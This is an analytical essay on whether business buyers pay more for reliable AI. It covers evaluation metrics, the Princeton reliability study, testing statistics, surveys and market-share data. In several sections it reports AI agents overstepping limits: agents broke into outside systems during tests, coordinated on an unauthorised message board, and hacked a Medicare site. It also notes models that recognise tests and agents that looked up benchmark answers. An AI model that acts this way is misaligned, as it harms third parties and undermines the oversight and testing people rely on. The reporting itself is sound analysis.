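George Akerlof described how a market can lose its good suppliers when buyers can't judge quality in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose half of all AI suppliers offer a careful service, which costs them $8 per job and is worth $10 to the buyer. The other half offer a careless service, which costs them $2 and is worth $4. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7. At that price, careful suppliers would lose $1 on every job, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only careless suppliers remain, they pay no more than $4. A careful supplier and a buyer would both gain from a deal at $9, but the buyer has no reason to believe that a supplier asking for $9 is careful.

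If the careful service cost only $6 to provide, its suppliers would stay in business. But they would get the same $7 as everyone else, so each could make an extra $4 per job by becoming careless.

Akerlof showed that a market can vanish when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

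### Reputation needs a lasting premium

Unlike someone selling a used car, an AI supplier hopes to serve the same customers for years. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains how repeat business can keep a supplier honest. A supplier that secretly cuts corners saves money until its customers notice and leave. It will stay careful only if it expects to earn more from keeping them than it could save by cheating them, so the price has to stay above cost.

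Shapiro (1983) worked out how far above in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. The lowest price that keeps a supplier honest is

*c*₁ + *r*(*c*₁ − *c*₀)

where *c*₁ is the cost of careful work, *c*₀ is the cost of careless work, and *r* is the interest rate over the time customers take to notice the difference. With costs of $8 and $2 and interest of 10% a year, the price must be at least $8.60 if customers notice after one year and $9.99 if they notice after three. If they take ten years, it must be $17.56, which is far more than the $10 the work is worth to them.

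Reputation protects buyers much better against frequent errors than against rare disasters. A company that gives a model 1,000 jobs a year will soon notice if the model gets 5% of them wrong. If the model causes a disaster once in 10,000 jobs, the company will wait ten years on average to see one, and even then it might have been bad luck.

Equally reliable suppliers will push the price down to cost only if buyers can see that they are equally reliable. If buyers can't, they have a reason to distrust a very low price, because a supplier that earns no premium for its reputation has none to lose if it lets quality slip. Better public tests could therefore both help buyers find reliable models and shrink the premium they pay for them. Much of that premium wouldn't be profit anyway. In Shapiro's theory, a new supplier has to sell good work at the price of poor work until customers trust it, and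 the later premium only makes up for that loss.

### What can be measured?

Buyers can easily check service reliability, since anyone can log how often a model is unavailable. Task reliability is harder.

One way to measure reliability is to run each task several times and count the tasks that the model gets right every time. Researchers call the result pass^k, where *k* is the number of runs. A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any run succeeds. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can test five answers and keep the one that works, but a company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised needs it to be right every time, so pass^5 is more relevant.

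Another approach is to measure how long a task can be before the model becomes unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

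METR (2026) gives a formula for other success rates. The horizon at success rate *p* is

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a *β* of about 0.8, which would put its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. That is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

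Horizons have grown very fast since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

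Buyers can't use these figures to tell which of two leading models is more reliable, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) test suite at the time took people eight hours or more. Even a tenfold difference in horizon is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

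Horizons also seem to be much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison probably overstates how unreliable the models are, because real work is messier than a test and some of it may be impossible for anyone, but buyers' work is likely to be messy too.

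A model can also be useful to a buyer if it signals when it might be wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. But a model that is right on 70% of tasks and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and a buyer still can't use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. That takes discrimination, which is measured as the chance that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

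A model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, depends largely on whether it admits when it doesn't know. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two small OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and the other 22%, but the first got 75% wrong and the second only 26%, because the second declined to answer about half of the questions. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the first model, which is worse for most purposes.

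### The Princeton study of reliability

The fullest attempt to measure all this comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They are at Princeton University, and first released their study in February 2026. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it does the same task.
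- **Robustness** is whether it copes with technical faults, changes of format and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether its confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on revealing private data, and how much harm results.

The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed details such as date formats, and made a fifth of calls to tools and outside services go wrong. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged safety.

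Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency and discrimination hardly did. Most models handled technical faults well, yet on GAIA several did much worse when someone reworded the question. An agent that reads a question slightly differently can run the wrong web search, and each later step builds on that mistake.

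Since February, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker also corrected an error in its consistency measure, which had given a task no credit unless all five runs agreed. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 under the old formula and scores 0.36 under the new one. This error partly explains the low consistency scores in the February version, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, while an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average about 0.2.

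Rabanser and colleagues found that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were about equally reliable, which they call an industry-wide plateau. This counts against the forecast, because a supplier can't charge extra for being more reliable than its rivals if it isn't. Claude models did have the best calibration, and on τ-bench only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that helped at all to separate good results from bad ones. A buyer who sends doubtful cases to human staff might pay extra for useful confidence scores. But all 15 models were closed, so the study didn't compare the reliability of the big labs' models with that of open-weight ones, the comparison that matters most for prices.

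The study's stated limits are that it uses only two tests, with one software setup for each, and that other researchers could reasonably define reliability differently. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through the results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect that because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

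### Is reliability separate from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them. But among the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, the more accurate ones were almost always more reliable. The correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Part of this correlation is built into the scoring. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety. Most of the correlation comes from predictability, whose own correlation with accuracy is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Predictability is measured with a Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent can score higher on this measure just because it is more accurate. For example, an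 agent that always claims to be 90% sure would score 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, but only 0.59 if it were right half the time.

Consistency has the opposite problem. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard got only 16.7% of tasks right, but it scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, presumably because it failed at most tasks every time. It makes more sense to compare agents that are about equally accurate. This table shows the six most accurate agents:

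| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistent outcomes | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 66.5% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These six agents differ very little in overall reliability but a lot in specific kinds of reliability. The most accurate agent was almost useless at identifying its own failures, while two less accurate ones were fairly good at it. So equally capable models can differ in ways that matter to a buyer, but the buyer has to know which kind of reliability it needs.

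Other evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that newer models made more stable and consistent choices about risk because they were more likely to calculate which option had the best average outcome. This suggests consistency comes with better reasoning. In *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), an agent built on GPT-4.1 was best at completing tasks, scoring 7.75 against 7.20 for one built on Claude Opus 4.8. But the Claude agent scored 8.90 for both resisting hallucination and safety, while the GPT-4.1 agent scored 6.40 and 6.10. Most of the scores came from a single setup, so they are only indicative. GPT-4.1 was also more than a year old by then, so the more reliable agent used the newer model.

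METR finds that 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons, and it expects the same at higher success rates. GPT-5, for example, raised the previous record for each by about a quarter. These results are compatible with Princeton's, though they seem to conflict, because METR measures how often a model succeeds, while Rabanser and colleagues try to measure what its failures are like. Buyers get fewer errors as models improve, but their ability to predict where the errors will be has improved much less.

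Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, and accept it only for models with nearly perfect accuracy. Under their formula, a model with 80% accuracy can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.36, if it has the same chance of success on every task, to 1, if it always solves the same tasks. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is about 0.96. So for any fixed job, suppliers can differ less in consistency as their models improve. A reliability premium should therefore last longest on work that even the best models still often get wrong, though buyers there may mostly be paying for capability.

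### Why testing can't settle the matter

Suppose a company tests a model on *n* invoices and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *f*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean invoices, the model might still get nearly one in a hundred wrong. To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 clean invoices.

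Comparing two good models takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 98.5% of the time, the company would need to test each on roughly 7,700 invoices. If it used old invoices with known amounts and paid 20 cents a run, the test would cost about $3,100. If each error costs $60, the better model is worth 30 cents more per invoice, so the company would have to process more than 10,000 invoices before the test paid for itself. A large bank can easily reach that volume, but a small firm has to rely on someone else's test or on the supplier's reputation.

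Testing is least informative about the failures that do the most damage. Rabanser and colleagues report that severe rule violations were rare on τ-bench, but 26 tasks run five times each make only 130 trials. Even if a model had no violations in those trials, its true rate could be over 2%, and the uncertainty is greater because repeated runs of one task aren't independent. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers can't run the three billion hours of test flights needed to confirm that rate, so they estimate it from the known failure rates of parts and backups. They can't yet make such an estimate for a large AI model, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough.

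Even a large test can mislead if it is faulty. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that evaluations of reliability have reliability problems too. The Princeton team used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Models seemed much better calibrated without the faulty tasks, because they were no longer penalized for being confident about correct answers. The team also found that its GAIA agents could reach a file containing the answers, and that many had looked up the answers online.

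The result also depends on the software around the model. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on one test with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the researchers' software. So buyers can't assume a model will be as reliable in their own software as it was in someone else's test.

Models also change faster than outsiders can test them. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every couple of months. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and doesn't test every model, and Princeton has paused adding new models to HAL. A buyer therefore often has to judge a new model by its predecessor's record, which the Princeton results suggest predicts some kinds of reliability better than others.

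A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The Princeton team removed file names from its setup after finding that they revealed the test's name. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that this model showed more signs of recognising tests. If a model behaves better under test, the results will overstate its reliability in ordinary use, and running more trials won't correct that.

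### Who can vouch for a model?

Independent testers can confirm what score a specific version of a model got in a specific setup. That is much better evidence than a supplier's claim, but the testers partly depend on the suppliers. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens. OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton team computing credits.

Suppliers sometimes also control what testers can publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where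 the redactions mattered. Even without these restrictions, the reports wouldn't help a bank choose a model for invoices, because they cover dangerous capabilities and the pace of research.

Certificates usually cover a company's procedures and give buyers little information about how often its model makes mistakes. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and availability. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Both can expose a badly run supplier, but two suppliers with the same certificate can have models with very different error rates.

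Legal standards could fill this gap, but they may measure the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be robust. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act defines robustness too narrowly, mainly as resilience to technical faults, for which the Act suggests backups and fail-safe mechanisms. In the Princeton study, most models already handled technical faults well but differed much more in how they responded to reworded instructions. A supplier might therefore meet the legal standard with a model that handles reworded instructions poorly.

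A certificate can be a bad sign if the seller pays for it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites that paid TRUSTe for a seal vouching for their privacy practices were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. TRUSTe did little checking, and the sites that people had reason to distrust had the most to gain from a seal.

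Audits can be much more reliable when the company being audited doesn't choose or pay the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Crash ratings already give car buyers a similar check, and insurers could provide one for AI because they lose money when a model they have approved fails.

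## Do business buyers choose on reliability, or only say so?

Business buyers often call reliability their biggest problem with AI, but few give it as their reason for choosing a supplier or paying more. In 2026, AI agents from several leading labs broke into other organisations' systems, but there was little sign that customers left those labs.

### What buyers say they want

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how companies use AI agents. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems that companies were using or piloting. Asked for their top priority in developing agents, 38% of respondents chose "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance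 and 3% chose governance. The teams interviewed also put correct results ahead of security.

These developers evidently worry more about task reliability than behavioural safety. But the question was about building an agent, and a developer can rank reliability first without expecting to buy it. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the project received gifts from companies that sell AI, including Amazon, Google and IBM.

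Other surveys deal more directly with purchasing. Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) covers how organisations choose AI suppliers. Wang, Kahl and Xu's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026) reports a survey of executives for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Garg's *Proof Before Premium*, produced for the software review company G2, analyses interviews about AI pricing.

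| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor's interest | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum, June 2025 | 876 decision-makers | Sells research and promotion to technology companies | Expertise in AI 52%, data and privacy controls 51%, price 45%, regulatory expertise 17% |
| Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026 | 100 senior executives at very large companies | Invests in OpenAI | 65% prefer established suppliers' products where available, citing trust, integration and simple purchasing |
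| Garg, undated | 588 business professionals | Advises AI vendors on pricing | Spending justified by efficiency 64%, measurable returns 31%, accuracy and quality 5% |

Futurum doesn't list reliability as a criterion, though some respondents may have had it in mind when they chose expertise. Garg's 5% probably understates how much buyers care about accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also saves staff time, which counts as efficiency.

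Garg also reports that 66% of respondents would accept only a modest premium for AI, and only if the seller could justify it. Another 14% would pay more for clearly superior AI, and 14% would refuse any premium. That leaves some room for a reliability premium, but not much. The sample included people who sell AI (in one part of the analysis, 160 respondents answered as vendors and 151 as buyers), so these percentages may partly reflect sellers' views. G2 used AI to classify the answers.

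The trust that Wang, Kahl and Xu describe may be in the supplier rather than the model. Their main example of an established supplier is Microsoft, which Kahn reported used Claude in some of its office software and OpenAI's models elsewhere. A company that buys from Microsoft out of trust lets Microsoft choose the model. That trust may also depend on not having tried the alternatives. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, developers' satisfaction with Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, after they tried Cursor.

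### Limiting agents instead of buying better ones

Pan and colleagues asked how companies could use agents when reliability was such a problem. They found that teams mostly limited what agents could do on their own. In 68% of the deployed systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. One team let its agent write bug reports but not change any live system. Others made agents work in a sealed test environment until their output passed a set of checks, or gave them only the access rights of the person they were helping. Just over half of the systems served the company's own employees, who could catch mistakes before customers saw them.

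Such limits can make a much better model unnecessary. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. To have the same chance over 50 steps, it would need to get 99.8% right, or make one-fifth as many mistakes per step. A company can buy a model that reliable, if one is available, or pay someone to check the work four more times, and most of these companies chose the human checks.

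Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, found much the same in 138 conference talks by practitioners. Delays, made-up answers and other errors had hurt users' confidence, so teams started agents on simple tasks and gradually gave them more freedom.

Supervision still seemed common a year later. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) found that businesses' token use stayed level through the working week and dropped sharply at weekends, like the rest of their card spending. They conclude that people direct and supervise most business AI. This may overstate it, because an agent that someone starts on Monday morning and ignores until the evening would produce the same pattern. But the weekend drop does imply that few companies leave agents working around the clock.

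The interviews do offer some evidence that buyers pay for better results. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, and many named the best ones then available from Anthropic or OpenAI. They typically tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever did their own work best. Price hardly mattered, because even an expensive model cost very little to run compared with the doctors and senior engineers whose time it saved. This fits the earlier invoice example. However, the teams chose the model that performed best overall, so their choices don't show how much they valued reliability apart from capability.

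Some teams also kept old models running after better ones came out, because a new model could break instructions and tests they had tuned to the old one. Wang, Kahl and Xu similarly found that many OpenAI customers stayed on earlier models that "work well enough". These buyers want the model they tested in March to behave the same way in September, a kind of consistency that no leaderboard measures. A supplier can provide it by keeping old models on sale. That might bring in steadier revenue, but it also lets customers avoid paying for the newest model.

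### Why a ranking isn't a price

Futurum's press release reports a survey in which respondents could choose several criteria, and 52% chose expertise while 45% chose price. It says that 52% of organisations prioritise expertise over price. The figures show only that at least 7% of respondents chose expertise and not price, because everyone who chose price could also have chosen expertise.

Even a true ranking wouldn't show what a buyer would pay, because that depends on how much the products differ. Suppose two buyers truthfully rank reliability first. Supplier A gets 98.2% of jobs right and charges 20 cents per job, while supplier B gets 98% right and charges 12 cents. For a buyer with $60 at stake in each job, A's extra reliability is worth 12 cents, which is more than the 8-cent price difference, so A is the better choice. For a buyer with $5 at stake, it is worth only one cent, so B is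 the better choice. If A and B were equally reliable, both buyers would choose B and could still say that reliability mattered most.

Surveys often ask people whether they would pay more without naming a price. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reports that 61% of millennials and 42% of Gen Z said they would pay for AI if it gave better, more accurate answers. The figures come from a 2025 report by Pearl, which sells AI answers backed by human experts. Respondents can say yes to such a question without spending anything, and someone who would pay ten cents a month gives the same answer as someone who would pay $100.

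### Experiments that attach a price

In a choice experiment, people pick between products that differ in price and other features. Researchers estimate how much each feature and each dollar of price changes the chance that someone picks a product. Suppose a feature adds 0.56 to a product's score in the statistical model, and each dollar off the price adds 0.05. The feature is then worth $11.20, because people would be equally happy with the feature or an $11.20 discount.

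*Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert 2021; journal version 2022) reports a German experiment of this kind on personal AI assistants. People valued assistants that could explain their decisions, but a small cost cancelled that value. They hardly cared how much energy the assistant used. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would do little to bring about explainable or sustainable AI, and that governments would have to regulate. The energy result matters for AI safety because wasted energy mostly harms people other than the user, as a dangerous model would.

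Americans put a higher value on privacy in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou, who works at the company Profound, asked 1,999 AI users in June 2026 to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. The feature they valued most, at $11.20 a month, was a promise that no human would read their conversations. They valued privacy features more for sensitive tasks. The estimate may be too high for the public as a whole, because nobody had to pay and it leaves out the times when people rejected both subscriptions.

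The same survey illustrates how little trust can affect people's choices. Among people who ranked both, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. The two also turned about the same share of users into paying customers, 34% for Claude and 32% for ChatGPT. Zou argues that Claude earns trust through use, since 76% of its users ranked it in their top three, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. But people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it.

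*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but those who would pay weren't willing to pay significantly more than other paying customers. The odds ratio for a monthly payment was 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance of paying to about 60%. If businesses behave the same way, reliability may help a supplier win customers without letting it raise its price. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found that certification labels increased adoption by increasing trust, but this doesn't establish that people would pay more for a certified product.

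Experiments with real money are more convincing. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents if they succeeded. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the tool and paid the drawn price rather than their own bid. Participants therefore had no reason to bid more or less than the tool was worth to them. Someone who expected to succeed 60% of the time with the tool should bid 30 cents, or 45 cents if a better tool raised that to 90%.

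*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) used bids to measure how much people would pay for a label guaranteeing that an AI service wouldn't leak their data. The average bid was close to what the expected losses justified, and people who chose to use the personalised AI bid more than that. This is the best experimental evidence here for the forecast, because it suggests people will pay for safety when they are certain of getting it. According to the paper, many real labels can't offer that certainty. A leak in the experiment also cost the bidder money, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would pay to protect others.

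These results all come from individuals, mostly choosing for themselves. A company's purchasing department might pay more because it often has more at stake, or less because it compares offers more carefully. The ideal experiment would offer real buyers the same model at several prices and levels of proven accuracy, and see which they chose.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

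Other suppliers had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

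The incident that drew the strongest government reaction had happened earlier. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending on June 19 when it hacked into an Australian website for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but didn't email the agency responsible until September 10. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

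Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was extremely concerned about OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website and said the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks.

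Australia responded mainly as a regulator. Information Age describes a government taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and a stronger case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The government had little spending to withhold as a customer. Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025) puts OpenAI's first government contract, with the Treasury, at only $50,000.

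### Did customers leave?

Ramp's data show no loss of OpenAI customers after July, though we would expect one if buyers punish unsafe suppliers. The May and July figures come from *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), and the September and October figures come from Kharazian's November update.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
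|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | Almost 44% | About 40% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI held its share after the break-in at Hugging Face, and in August it was growing faster than Anthropic. Kharazian attributed this to developers' enthusiasm for OpenAI's latest products and to the high cost and data-storage terms of Anthropic's Fable.

Ramp's measure would miss customers who only cut back, though, because it counts any business that makes a payment during the month. A company that stopped using OpenAI's agents but kept one ChatGPT subscription would still count. OpenAI hasn't reported losing any large contract over the incidents, but companies rarely announce such losses.

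Buyers don't seem to have turned away from AI in general either. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid for any AI was nearly 56% in July and 56.8% in October. Kharazian's monthly changes imply a slight fall to about 55% in August, just after the break-in. But August is a holiday month, and Ramp sometimes revises its figures, so the fall may mean nothing.

Revenue gives no clearer sign of a penalty. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, which makes it less likely that the later stall was a delayed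 penalty for the incidents. OpenAI also told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, when the break-in happened and news of the Medicare breach first appeared.

Both articles link the autumn slowdown to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. The poor reception can't fully explain the slowdown, because revenue was already flat in October and the model came out in November.

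Lower prices probably explain more. Ramp's customers spent only 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September, but if OpenAI's prices fell by 21%, the average drop in Ramp's data, they bought about 29% more tokens. Customers who were avoiding OpenAI for safety reasons would hardly have bought more.

The revenue figures are also uncertain. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was well below what investors had believed. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number. Landymore says the number combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use the products, so a change in OpenAI's forecast might raise or lower it.

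The Medicare breach is a slightly better test, because it involved only OpenAI and became public in the last week of September. Over the following month, the share of businesses paying OpenAI stayed the same, while Anthropic's share rose 1.1 percentage points and that of SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose 2.2. If OpenAI would otherwise have gained as much as Anthropic, the news left it with about 2.5% fewer customers than it would have had.

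Even that small estimate is probably too high. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days before the breach made international news, and launched the much cheaper Haiku 5.5 in early October. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's growth to its programming tool and a popular consumer agent. Ramp's data also covers American businesses, many of which may never have heard of the Australian breach.

Buyers may have had good reasons not to react. The break-ins mostly happened in internal tests and harmed outsiders rather than the labs' customers. The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a bank could reasonably decide that the breach was weak evidence about the product it was buying. And a customer who wanted to leave would have struggled to find a leading supplier without incidents, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had all had them too. Because these suppliers all failed at about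 the same time, market shares can't show how much buyers care about reliability.

Companies seem willing to keep buying AI after security problems of their own. DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations had experienced AI-related security incidents or found vulnerabilities, yet most respondents had deployed several new AI systems in the past six months. DigiCert sells digital security products, so it benefits from making AI look risky, and a vulnerability that a company finds and fixes is much less serious than a breach.

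### Buyers who want fewer safety limits

Some buyers see a supplier's safety limits as a defect. According to *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal*, the US defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after a dispute over safeguards on surveillance. The label implies that the department couldn't depend on Anthropic. For a military buyer, a model that might refuse an order can seem as unreliable as one that might break down, even if the refusal protects other people.

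The dispute also forced OpenAI to revise its own defence deal, so a strict supplier didn't simply lose business to a more permissive one. The department can also officially declare a supplier a risk, whereas a company that dislikes a supplier's limits can only go elsewhere. Private buyers don't seem to have followed the department's lead, since nearly 45% of Ramp's businesses were paying Anthropic in October.

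Ordinary businesses have milder versions of the same complaint. For example, safety filters blocked some of the professional tasks in SemiAnalysis's test. In the invoice example, where a correct result is worth $10, a filter that wrongly blocked one job in 50 would cost the company nearly 20 cents per job, about as much as running the model. The company benefits little if the filter mainly prevents crimes against other people.

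The complaints about Anthropic keeping Fable users' data for 30 days may be another example. AI companies often keep such records to look for misuse. If that was Anthropic's reason, a measure meant to protect other people made the product less attractive to customers. They might still pay more for a model that protects their own data and gets their work right.

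## Where is AI reliability already sold at a price?

Service reliability has the clearest prices. Labs and cloud companies typically charge 75% to 100% more to run the same model faster or more dependably. Some suppliers sell task reliability indirectly by charging only for finished work, and a few insurers cover losses from AI that performs badly.

### Paying to go first

When more requests arrive than a supplier's computers can handle, some are delayed or fail. Most large suppliers let customers pay more to have their requests handled first, or less to have them handled last. The model is the same either way, so the price difference can't be a payment for capability.

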